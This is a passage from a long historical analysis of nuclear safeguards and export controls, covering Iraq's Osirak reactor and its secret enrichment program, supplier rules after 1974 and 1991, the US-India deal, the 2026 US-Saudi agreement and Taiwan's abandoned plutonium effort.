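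Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, was the best-known critic of these arrangements. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, a 1981 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976, and that Iraq received notice of each visit. After Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for several months. In January 1981 they worked there at night in a blackout, partly by torchlight. They had no access to the Italian hot cells, which would come under safeguards only when Iraq first put nuclear material in them.

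Iraqi scientists have given conflicting accounts of whether Iraq could have secretly made plutonium at Osirak. Imad Khadduri called the idea "delusional", because the French would have noticed the refuelling and Iraq had too little fuel to carry on without them. Khidhir Hamza wrote in 1998, with the former inspector David Albright, that the Iraqis had expected to get around the cameras and remove uranium between inspectors' visits. By 2003 Hamza was saying that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult. He is a weak witness also because Albright later concluded that he had exaggerated his experience in Iraq.

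The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used new Iraqi sources, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq wanted Osirak for the skills it would need if it later acquired a better reactor outside safeguards, not to make plutonium for a bomb there. If she is right, the inspectors could have done their work perfectly without preventing Iraq from gaining those skills, because France had agreed to teach people to run the reactor.

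Gruemm was confident that his inspectors would have caught any diversion at Osirak, but he admitted that detection was not enough. He quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who thought safeguards were good as long as a country respected them. A country could repudiate them, or leave the treaty on three months' notice. Gruemm asked whether the Security Council would punish a violator as effectively as his department could find one.

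Osirak was a poor route to a bomb while France controlled the fuel and had staff on site. But experts in 1981 argued mostly about plutonium, and in 1990 Iraq planned to make a bomb from the enriched fuel itself.

### Israel's strike and the program that followed

Israel tried to stop Osirak before it started up. In April 1979 its agents damaged the two reactor cores with explosives at a French plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The UN Security Council strongly condemned it in Resolution 487 and called it a serious threat to the safeguards regime, according to the London Review of Books (1991). When IAEA inspectors regained access to the site that November, they found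 all 39 French fuel assemblies, 38 of them in the undamaged pool of Tammuz-2.

On 17 August 1981, US State Department analysts judged that Israel's strike on the reactor had temporarily set Iraq back by cutting its access to material and technical help, but might have increased Iraq's interest in weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

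Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, later supported that judgement with Iraqi evidence, concluding that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. In an earlier article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*, she wrote that Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons since the 1970s but had assigned no organisation, staff or budget to acquiring them. In September 1981 he set up a secret program with all three. He also released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison to work on it.

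Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 and $10 billion. Writers on the strike often repeat these figures, but they may rest on one person's recollection. They closely match an interview quoted in *Operation Opera*, in which a member of the program, probably Hamza, recalls that "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment". Other evidence confirms that the effort was very large. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* lists 10 major nuclear installations and more than 20 factories and state enterprises, though some date from before 1981.

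Tamsett argued that the strike worked because it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Bill Clinton also called the raid "a really good thing" in retrospect, according to FlaglerLive. Reiter answered that inspectors and the French would have prevented Iraq from making plutonium at Osirak, so the strike removed little that Iraq could have used. He added that Iraq had also not solved the weapon's design by 1991, a problem it would have faced with plutonium too.

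Braut-Hegghammer agrees with Tamsett that the strike pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder route, but they disagree about what Iraq would have done without it. Her evidence that Iraq had no organised program before June 1981 makes a long delay hard to believe, because there was little to delay. But Iraq was at war with Iran and had a leader who wanted the bomb, so it might have started such a program later even without the attack.

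Iraq also tried to replace Osirak. Talks with France moved slowly because the Iraqis seemed unsure about the site and the fuel, according to a British telegram of December 1981 in Nonproarchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023). France now insisted on Caramel fuel, and the talks failed. Around 1985 Iraq began studying a heavy-water reactor of its own, the same NRX type as CIRUS, and hoped to reuse pumps and other parts from the wreck of Osirak. It dropped the project in 1988 because it needed the money for enrichment.

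### Secret enrichment

Iraq's main enrichment method used calutrons, machines that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as too expensive. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their paths. The heavier uranium-238 atoms follow a slightly wider curve than the uranium-235 atoms, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which summarises the IAEA's reports, explains that the method suited Iraq because the country could build much of the equipment itself and did not need the sophisticated imports that newer methods require.

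Iraq built a calutron plant at Tarmiya and began a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, in the north. Each could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Neither had begun industrial production by 1991, and Iraq claimed to have made only about half a kilogram of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 per cent. That would contain about 20 grams of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in a significant quantity.

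Jafar at first told inspectors that the calutrons were for industrial development and reactor fuel. They could not have been for reactor fuel, because making fuel for a power reactor with calutrons would have used five times as much energy as the reactor would have got from it.

Iraq also worked on gas centrifuges, using West German technology. Reiter says centrifuges eventually became the program's main focus, but the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* ranks them below calutrons. The calutron plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat support that ranking, as does the fact that Iraq had only one working centrifuge by August 1990. Iraq planned to build 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994.

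As in Pakistan, much of the equipment came from abroad and also had ordinary industrial uses. Iraq imported 100 tons of high-strength steel, several thousand aluminium forgings and magnets for the motors of its centrifuges, enough for several thousand machines. It also obtained a Japanese high-speed camera and a German flash X-ray machine for work on the weapon, both useful for studying how an explosion compresses a metal core. IAEA inspectors later described a large and well-funded purchasing network. Iraqi officials claimed that the weapons project had avoided foreign help for fear of sting operations, but the many foreign centrifuge drawings Iraq held contradict this.

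Export controls did stop one method. Iraq spent heavily on separating isotopes with lasers, but several suppliers refused to sell it the equipment, especially copper vapour lasers. In 1987 it reduced the work to monitoring developments and moved key staff to the calutrons. The controls seem to have worked in this case because few firms made the lasers, whereas many sold steel and aluminium.

### The rest of Tuwaitha

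Before 1991 the IAEA inspected Tuwaitha twice a year. Its inspectors visited a small laboratory for making fuel, a storage building, the Soviet reactor and Tammuz-2. Thorne, who led one of the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists worked on chemical and laser enrichment and began developing the weapon itself.

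By Reiter's account, Jafar urged Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that leaving would prove Iraq's intentions and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Membership let Iraq show inspectors the ruins of Osirak while it secretly built other plants. Its declared research centre also gave it a public reason to employ nuclear scientists.

Uranium was easy to hide because the rules on it were loose. Gruemm explained in 1981 that the suppliers and Iraq had notified the IAEA of shipments of uranium concentrate to Iraq, but that the concentrate would come under safeguards only when Iraq purified it. Iraq also recovered uranium from its own phosphate ore as a by-product of making fertiliser. It turned much of its undeclared stock into metal or into uranium tetrachloride, the compound the calutrons needed.

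Iraq also secretly made about 6 grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity but important evidence of misuse. Iraq had only two working reactors, both under safeguards. IAEA inspectors later looked for a secret underground reactor and found no sign of one. Iraq therefore almost certainly made the plutonium in an inspected reactor, most likely the Soviet one, since Tammuz-2 was nearly useless for this.

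### The crash plan of August 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, before its enrichment plants were ready. Facing a war with an American-led coalition, Saddam ordered his scientists to make a bomb with highly enriched uranium extracted from the Soviet and French reactor fuel. NTI gives the plan's code name as Project 601.

Iraq could most easily use fuel that had never been in a reactor. It had 78 fresh Soviet assemblies containing 12.24 kg of uranium-235 and some French fuel plates containing 0.37 kg, which together came to about half a significant quantity. Used fuel contained more uranium-235, but it was radioactive and harder to process. (FAS gives 35.58 kg in the used fuel and describes all of it as 93 per cent enriched. That enrichment level cannot be right for all of it, because France had sent only about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Most of the rest was presumably Soviet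 fuel.) The IAEA later estimated that Iraq could have extracted around 25 kg of highly enriched uranium in total.

The scientists had to carry out the plan in several steps.

1. Dissolve the fresh and used fuel and extract the uranium chemically. They were ready to begin in January 1991.
2. Enrich part of the uranium further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges. By 1996 the IAEA had found no evidence of practical progress on the cascade.
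3. Turn the uranium into metal. They already had considerable experience with uranium metal.
4. Build the explosive assembly around the core. On 12 January 1991 they fixed the size of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that compress the core, but they had not settled the rest of the design.
5. Choose a test site and a way to deliver the weapon. They had got no further than plans and studies.

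Iraq timed its plan around the inspections. The IAEA accounted for the fuel in a routine inspection in November 1990. According to Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq intended to take the fuel after that visit and convert the uranium to metal by April 1991. On a twice-yearly schedule, the next inspection would have come around May.

Coalition bombing destroyed the processing equipment at Tuwaitha in January 1991, before Iraq had begun to extract the uranium. Iraq had prepared a diversion but had not carried it out. If the extraction and enrichment had worked, Iraq might have had enough uranium for one low-yield device by the end of 1991, though its scientists did not expect to assemble the device before the end of 1992.

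Outside experts disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb. In April 1992 weapon designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia studied captured documents and reportedly concluded that Iraq was at least three years from a working bomb when the war began. They were judging the long-term program, because nobody outside Iraq yet knew about the crash plan. Several experts familiar with the inspections later estimated that a crash effort using the reactor fuel might have taken 6 to 24 months. The low end of that range looks too short, because Iraq had no centrifuge cascade and had not finished its weapon design.

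### What inspectors found after the war

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and allowed inspectors to search undeclared sites. Iraq first replied that it had no such material.

A team of 35 reached Tuwaitha in mid-May and soon located most of the declared material. Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, but they readily showed the inspectors where it was. The secret work was much harder to trace. Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings, wrecked some further after the air raids and scattered rubble from elsewhere to obscure the evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one.

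Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron work then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. In late June a second team tracked the discs to a military camp, where guards refused to let the team in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying calutron equipment. On 7 July, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq declared its work on three methods of enriching uranium.

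Iraq still denied that it had worked on a weapon. In September the sixth team, acting on intelligence, searched two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents. Iraqi officials then held the inspectors in a car park for several days. One document was a progress report on an implosion bomb. It included calculations of how the bomb's core would compress and described work on the neutron source that would start the chain reaction. In October Iraq admitted that it had built its Al Atheer complex, south of Baghdad, partly to develop weapons.

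Even with these powers, inspectors did not uncover the crash plan in four years of work across the country. Iraq disclosed it in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programs, defected.

The third condition for keeping peaceful and military uses apart is that someone sees a breach in time. IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared fuel correctly in 1980, 1981 and 1990, and missed almost everything else. Comprehensive safeguards applied on paper to undeclared material too, but before 1991 the inspectors went only to places where Iraq had declared material. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, widened their access to other sites. American intelligence also missed much of the program, and some plants escaped the 1991 bombing partly because Washington did not know they existed. The declared fuel was vulnerable between visits. The IAEA estimated that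 a well-prepared country could turn fresh, highly enriched fuel into bomb parts within weeks, and Iraq expected inspectors only about every six months.

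## How supplier states tightened their rules after 1974 and 1991

Before India's 1974 nuclear test, each supplier largely negotiated its own terms with each customer. Over the next quarter-century, the main exporters adopted common rules, most of them in response to a particular failure in India, Pakistan or Iraq.

| Failure | Rule that answered it | When |
|---|---|---|
| India held that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful | Recipients promise not to make any nuclear explosive | 1978 |
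| India separated CIRUS plutonium in its own uninspected plant | Suppliers seek a say over reprocessing, and inspection of copied plants | 1978 |
| India and Pakistan kept some plants closed to inspectors | Comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply | 1978 in American law, 1992 among suppliers generally |
| Research reactors ran on fuel that could serve in a bomb | Conversion to fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent | From 1978 |
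| Pakistan and Iraq bought industrial equipment that no list covered | Controls on dual-use goods | 1992 |
| Iraq hid work in places that inspectors did not visit | The Additional Protocol | 1997 |

### The first reactions to India's test

In February 1972, State Department analysts listed the likely loss of American and other foreign help among India's reasons not to test a nuclear device, in a study published by the National Security Archive. When India tested in 1974, it at first lost little American help. Kissinger chose a mild public statement over a harsher draft from his own department, and the United States kept sending enriched uranium to the Tarapur power station. Later that year, it obtained India's written assurance that the station's fuel and plutonium would be used only for the station's needs.

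Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in May 1976, after two years of talks on stricter terms. The second reactor at Rajasthan was still unfinished, and the Soviet Union filled much of the gap, partly by selling heavy water for the station. Moscow took care to sell India nuclear technology only under safeguards, but Hungarian documents described by the National Security Archive indicate that it sometimes put good relations with India ahead of preventing proliferation. Soviet leaders began to see India as a proliferation problem only in the mid-1980s.

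The Canadian cut-off delayed the second Rajasthan reactor, which did not enter service until 1981. Because of it, India also learned to manage alone, much as Pakistan did at KANUPP. Indian engineers finished the reactor and built more like it, and most of India's power reactors still follow Canada's Candu design, according to *India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada's nuclear lab is helping* (Reevely, 2026). A supplier that punished India on its own could not stop other countries from selling to it.

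### Common rules for exporters

In 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already drawn up the trigger list, but France had not joined the treaty. France had also offered India reactors for Tarapur without safeguards, so an agreement that excluded France would have achieved little.

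The group had fifteen members when the IAEA published its guidelines in early 1978. A government buying anything on the trigger list had to promise formally that it would not use the item for any nuclear explosive device. This ruled out the argument India had used, since a buyer could no longer claim that an explosion for digging canals was allowed. The buyer also had to accept IAEA safeguards on the supplied items and ask the supplier before passing them on.

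The guidelines were stricter about reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water plants. Suppliers were to show restraint in exporting them, and safeguards would also apply to plants that the recipient later built with the same technology. France had obtained a similar clause from Pakistan in 1976. Such a rule would have required inspections at India's separation plant at Trombay, which Indian engineers built using American drawings.

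The guidelines were weaker on reprocessing itself. They encouraged suppliers to make reprocessing subject to mutual agreement where practicable, but did not require it. The guidelines also had no legal force, and each government decided for itself whether a sale complied.

The suppliers failed to agree to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. France and West Germany, which had plants to sell, resisted the requirement. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to provide Brazil with reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer could therefore still accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of the rest of its nuclear program, as India did.

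### The 1978 American law and the fuel for Tarapur

The US Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. Countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states had to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards if they wanted American reactors or fuel. The act also required the US to stop nuclear exports to any such country that exploded a nuclear device, unless the president waived this requirement.

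Congress wrote similar conditions into section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs new cooperation agreements. Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict controls, lists nine conditions. Three of them are permanent safeguards on transferred material, American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses that material, and an American right to demand exports back if the partner tests a nuclear device. None of these three appeared in the clause that covered the heavy water for CIRUS.

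The 1978 act also applied to existing customers. In the 1963 Tarapur agreement, the United States had promised to supply the station's fuel, and India had promised to use no other. Because India had accepted inspection at Tarapur but not at all its plants, the act barred the promised exports after a grace period of about two years.

India replied that one party could not rewrite an agreement by passing a law at home. Mrs Gandhi had made nearly the same point to Trudeau in 1971, when Canada tried to add its own reading of "peaceful purposes". Her argument was stronger this time because the promise of fuel was explicit.

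In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two fuel shipments to India. President Carter overruled it the next month, partly because he wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Congress could stop him only if both houses objected. The House voted against the shipments 298 to 98, but the Senate upheld them 48 to 46.

The two governments ended the dispute in 1982 by letting France supply the fuel instead of the United States. India kept the station under IAEA safeguards. After the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, India bought fuel from China and later Russia.

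Tarapur kept running, and India never accepted comprehensive safeguards. The United States lost its position as the station's only supplier, which its own lawyers had identified in 1972 as its one significant means of pressure, and gave other customers a reason to doubt American contracts. The two governments also kept disputing whether India could reprocess the used fuel. India argued that the American failure to deliver had freed it to do so, while Washington insisted that India still needed American consent. India left the fuel in storage for decades, so the old contract still had some effect.

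The United States could have asked for comprehensive safeguards in 1963, though India would probably have refused and France was offering easier terms. Imposing them later gave India a legitimate complaint of its own.

### Changing the fuel in research reactors

Most of these reforms concerned promises and inspection, but converting research reactors to lower-enriched fuel made the supplied item itself less useful for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had exported many small reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, which lets a compact core produce an intense supply of neutrons. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began developing substitute fuels enriched to less than 20 per cent.

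The engineers had to fit much more uranium into the same space. A fuel plate containing 1 gram of uranium enriched to 93 per cent holds 0.93 grams of uranium-235. At 19.75 per cent, the usual level for replacement fuel, a plate needs 0.93 ÷ 0.1975 = 4.7 grams of uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235, and in practice somewhat more, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Denser fuel compounds made this possible for most reactors, although some of the most powerful ones still lack a suitable substitute.

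The added uranium-238 also causes the reactor to make more plutonium. The plate in this example would contain 3.8 grams of uranium-238 instead of 0.07. Suppliers accepted this because the amount of plutonium is small and it is in radioactive used fuel, which makes it much harder to extract than the uranium in fresh fuel.

If Iraq's reactor fuel had been enriched below 20 per cent, its 1990 crash plan for a weapon would have required enriching all the uranium first, and Iraq had no working enrichment plant. Its refusal of low-enriched Caramel fuel for Osirak is some evidence of how much it valued the original highly enriched fuel. Pakistan converted PARR-1 to low-enriched fuel in the early 1990s, and more than a hundred research reactors and isotope plants worldwide have now either converted or closed. Conversion offers no protection against a reactor like CIRUS, which made its plutonium from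 natural uranium.

### New controls after Iraq

In March 1991, two months before inspectors began work in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group held its first full meeting for over a decade, in The Hague. By the time it met in Warsaw in April 1992, the inspectors had uncovered much of Iraq's program, and the group adopted two major changes. Under one, members would supply trigger-list items only to countries under comprehensive safeguards, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. This extended the main American condition of 1978 to the other suppliers.

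They also agreed to control about 65 kinds of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The list includes the high-strength steel and inverters that Pakistan had bought, and the high-speed cameras and flash X-ray machines that helped Iraq study explosions. A company needs a licence to export such goods, and its government is supposed to refuse the licence if the goods might go to a weapons program or an uninspected nuclear plant. Governments tell each other about refusals so that a rejected buyer cannot simply order from another country.

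The IAEA answered Iraq's hidden work with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that countries can add to their safeguards. It completed the model text in 1997, after North Korea's secret work had exposed similar gaps, as Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, explains. The protocol gave inspectors several kinds of access that they had lacked in Iraq:

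- They can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at short notice, which would have opened the rest of Tuwaitha to them.
- They can visit workshops that make centrifuges, and research laboratories, even if these hold no nuclear material.
- They receive information about uranium mines, research and relevant imports.
- They can take environmental samples, which may contain traces of enrichment or reprocessing.
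- They can ask for "complementary access" to undeclared places to settle questions about a country's declarations.

The last of these matters most for a plant like Tarmiya, which Iraq built away from its declared sites. But inspectors must have a reason to look there, and in 1990 even American intelligence had missed much of the Iraqi program. The protocol also would not have prevented Iraq from seizing declared reactor fuel between inspections.

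The protocol is voluntary. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 countries and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, have ratified one. Iran began applying one under its 2015 nuclear agreement but stopped in 2021, three years after the United States withdrew from that agreement.

### The exemption for India

India remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Under the 1992 rules, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not sell it new reactors or fuel. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to reopen nuclear trade with India. India would divide its nuclear plants into civilian and military lists, open only the civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, and continue its voluntary moratorium on testing.

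In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed the president to exempt India from the US requirement for comprehensive safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree unanimously to make its own exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until India restated its moratorium on nuclear testing, and the group approved the exemption on 6 September 2008.

As India decided whether to list the CIRUS reactor as civil or military, the Canadian government said the reactor's fate would be "a matter of particular interest", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in October 2005. Leonard Spector, whose book had documented Pakistan's program, objected to India's expected decision to call it military. A military listing would have openly contradicted the 1956 promise, while a civil one would have brought inspectors into the complex where India did its weapons work.

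India avoided both by offering to close the reactor, and shut it down at the end of 2010. It kept the plutonium, returning none to Canada or the United States. Rajaraman estimated that CIRUS made about 9 kg a year from 1963 to 1991, which would total about 260 kg for those years alone, or more than thirty significant quantities.

Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment was among the best-known opponents of the American deal with India. In March 2006 Dawn reported his argument that India had broken its pledge to Canada in 1974 and that the deal would now help its bomb program. He thought this violated Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons. If India imported fuel for its civil reactors, it could save its own scarce uranium for military ones, even though no supplier was proposing to send uranium for weapons.

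A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. One of India's standard 220-megawatt power reactors produces about 750 megawatts of heat. At 80 per cent of full output and the usual burn-up of 6,700 megawatt-days per tonne, it uses about 33 tonnes of uranium a year. If India imported that fuel and put 33 tonnes of its own uranium through a reactor like CIRUS at a burn-up of 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, it would obtain about 30 kg of plutonium.

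India could not have done this for every reactor it fuelled with imports, because it also needed reactors in which to irradiate the freed uranium. In 2008 its two plutonium-production reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, would together have used about 36 tonnes of uranium a year at 70 per cent of full output. Imports for a single power reactor could therefore have freed nearly all the uranium these two needed. To turn much more uranium into plutonium for weapons, India would have had to build more production reactors or remove fuel early from the power reactors on its military list. India does not publish how it uses its own uranium, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the imports made to its weapons program.

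Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal argued that it would bring more reactors under international inspection. Of India's 22 power reactors running or under construction, six were already under safeguards or due to be, and India agreed to raise that number to 14. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, welcomed the plan. India also accepted an Additional Protocol, although critics considered it a weak version. The embargo had not prevented India from building weapons, and supporters saw little point in continuing to punish its electricity program.

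The inspections give suppliers reasonable assurance that their own uranium stays in civil reactors. They do much less to limit India's arsenal, because India chose which reactors to keep military and can build more. The critics also had a sound point about precedent, since India obtained nearly the same trade as countries that had joined the treaty and given up nuclear weapons, without doing either. But India had by then gone without most foreign nuclear supply for more than thirty years, so the agreement did not simply pardon it for CIRUS.

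The Bush administration had argued that its nuclear deal with India would lead to sales of American reactors, but no American company has sold one there since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association.

### New uranium for India

Canada signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2010, and the Canadian company Cameco sold India uranium under a five-year contract from 2015. In March 2026 Cameco signed a larger contract, worth about C$2.6 billion (US$1.9 billion), to deliver nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035 (Anews, *Canadian uranium giant Cameco signs $2.6B supply deal with India*, 2026).

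If the weight is for uranium oxide, as is usual in the trade, the contract provides about 940 tonnes of uranium a year, which would fuel about 28 of India's 220-megawatt reactors by the calculation above. India wants to increase its nuclear capacity from 8.8 to 100 gigawatts by 2047, according to *India, Canada sign $1.9 bn uranium pact to strengthen energy cooperation* (Keshari, 2026). Its own uranium could meet only about a quarter of projected demand, according to *Why India's $2.6 bn uranium pact with Canada matters* (Singh, 2026).

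In July 2026, Australia also completed the administrative arrangement needed for long-term uranium exports to India under IAEA safeguards, according to IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India's nuclear power projects* (2026). Reevely reported in October that the American consortium running Canada's national nuclear laboratory was helping to develop a new fuel that could reduce Canadian uranium sales to India.

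### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that could lead to uranium enrichment on Saudi soil. The US government has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts comprehensive safeguards, but its leaders have said it would seek a bomb if Iran obtained one.

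The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of whether enrichment would be worthwhile. If both governments then agree in writing, enrichment could begin, up to 5 per cent uranium-235. They could raise the limit to 20 per cent after another study. Trump has said that the deal does not allow enrichment. Nobody has approved enrichment yet, but the deal lets the two governments do so later.

Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuges. The text also rules out sharing certain data, such as centrifuge designs. The Arms Control Association warns that information could still leak during the joint study or through Saudi regulators, and that the Saudi government might seize the plant if relations broke down. Khan learned centrifuge design while working at Almelo for a contractor, which is a reason to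 take the risk of leaks seriously. But a plant closed to local staff would be harder to copy than an ordinary one.

Earlier US administrations had wanted Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. As a senator, Marco Rubio helped write a bill to require both. As Secretary of State, he defended an agreement without either condition and told reporters that the United States would not make any deal "that leads to the risk of proliferation", according to AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026).

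In place of the protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. It lets inspectors enter sites used for the two countries' cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and take environmental samples. It doesn't cover mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone. It also doesn't appear to give inspectors access to undeclared sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

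These terms would help against a country that hid work in buildings next to inspected ones, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha, but would do little against a separate secret plant like Tarmiya. The IAEA could still request a special inspection under Saudi Arabia's existing safeguards, but it has rarely used that power.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Rubio's main argument is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise build its program with China or Russia. The same competition among suppliers weakened the terms offered to India in the 1950s and 1960s. Rubio's argument is better for selling reactors than for sharing enrichment technology, because neither China nor Russia has supplied Saudi Arabia with that technology, although both have worked with it on nuclear matters.

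The agreement also tests a rule that the United States promoted. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the Additional Protocol a condition for exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology, with an exception for countries that, "pending this", apply other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's Board, including regional ones. The United States might argue that the Saudi arrangement qualifies once the Board approves it. But "pending" implies that the country will adopt the protocol later, and Saudi Arabia has not committed to doing so.

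By 3 December 2026 the Senate had not voted on a resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement. The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses objected, and Trump could veto their objection. He has insisted that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement's text. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so the next Congress could still obstruct the deal in practice, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

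Saudi Arabia's neighbour, the United Arab Emirates, accepted stricter terms in 2009, agreeing to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants. American officials later called its agreement the "gold standard". But the Emirates also obtained a promise that their terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other countries in the region (Congressional Research Service, 2018). If Saudi Arabia gains the right to enrich uranium, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate.

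## Whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons programs more likely

India, Pakistan and Iraq all tried to build nuclear weapons, so their histories can't show how often civilian help leads to a weapons program. An estimate has to include countries that received similar help and never built a bomb. Taiwan is the closest match to India, because Canada sold it a research reactor of the same type as CIRUS.

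### Taiwan's search for plutonium

In 1967, before Taiwan's Canadian reactor was running, the Defence Ministry proposed acquiring the means to produce plutonium for weapons. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, talked him out of that plan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Taiwan still obtained the reactor in the late 1960s. The Barnes & Noble description of a later book by the former inspector David Albright calls the reactor the "central feature" of the weapons program.

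In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan ran its small nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device after about five years, as Taipei Times (1999) reported. Taiwan still needed a way to separate plutonium from used fuel, a step called reprocessing. On 14 September 1976, under foreign pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess used fuel.

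In 1977, IAEA inspectors detected attempts to use spent fuel from Taiwan's research reactor outside the facility, in violation of safeguards, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). That April, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter that Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a hot laboratory, the Taipei Times reported in 2007. American officials secretly confronted Taiwan's leaders in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Even then, they could not be sure the work had stopped, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

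It had not. The best witness is Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reports that he was deputy director of the nuclear research centre at a military institute when he vanished. Chang later said that the agency approached him in 1982, gave him a polygraph test and then met him every two or three months near a Taipei night market. In Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, he recalled that they talked mostly about what the government was buying for its weapons research.

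In January 1988 American officials smuggled Chang out of Taiwan. By March, under American pressure, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have extracted plutonium from spent fuel, the Los Angeles Times reported. The newspaper said Taiwan had also shut its largest civilian reactor. It must have meant the Canadian research reactor, which closed that year, although Taiwan's power reactors were much larger. Taiwan also gave up its heavy water.

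The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes Taiwan's aim as being able to make a bomb within a few months, without specifically intending to make one. India had kept a similar option open in the 1960s.

### Why Taiwan stopped and India did not

| | India | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian research reactor | No required inspection | IAEA safeguards |
| Separating plutonium | Own plant from 1964 | Pledge not to reprocess in 1976; secret plant unfinished in 1988 |
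| Dependence on Washington | Fuel for one power station | Fuel for a large planned share of its electricity, and American security backing |
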